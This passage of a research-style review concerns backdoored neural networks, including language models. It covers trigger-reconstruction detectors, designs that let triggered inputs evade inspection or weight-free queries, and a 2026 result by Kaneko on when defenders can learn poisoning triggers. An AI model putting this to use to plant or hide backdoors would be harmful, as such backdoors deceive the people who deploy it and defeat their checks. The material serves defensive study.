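This attack also leaves the feature encoder unchanged, so at the encoder's output, triggered images lie wherever a clean network would put them. Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger, one of which relies on separability in the features. On average, the detectors did little better than guessing. This suggests that these detectors have trouble telling the backdoored model from a clean one, but it doesn't show where triggered inputs lie relative to the target class.

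### Honest-looking models and clean-looking inputs

A backdoored model can pass inspection even though its triggered inputs are easy to separate from clean samples, as in the cosine network and probably the blood-cell classifier. A model can also fail inspection although its triggered inputs blend in, as when Neural Cleanse recovered the patch trigger from Xia and colleagues' merged networks. Passing inspection is therefore not evidence that triggered inputs blend in, and finding no separate cluster does not show that a model is clean.

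An attacker who writes the weights could in principle partly combine the signature routine with the added component that checked for the red square. The routine could substitute a clean airplane's representation, as that component did, instead of overriding the answer. A defender could then not detect the backdoor from queries or from the last hidden layer, but would still find the routine by reading the weights.

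In the cosine network, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so a defender who obtains one triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original from the triggered input. The same subtraction reveals z in the network of Bogdanov and colleagues. The signature backdoor is more robust, because seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

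In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that labelled examples are enough for a defender to recognise triggers in a broad class of data-poisoning backdoors, where the rule deciding which inputs count as triggered reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. Training learns the rule from those labelled examples, so a defender with as many from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does. A rule that is too hard to learn gives the attacker no advantage, because training can't install it either.

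Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger rule that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors planted through the weights or the randomness of training, so it doesn't apply to the cosine network or the near-collision.

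The result also doesn't imply that triggered inputs form a cluster, because the defender's copy can detect the trigger from the input itself, even if the attacked network's last layer no longer encodes it. And the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which access to the weights doesn't provide. Kaneko notes that an attacker can make these examples hard to obtain by keeping triggers rare or obscure.
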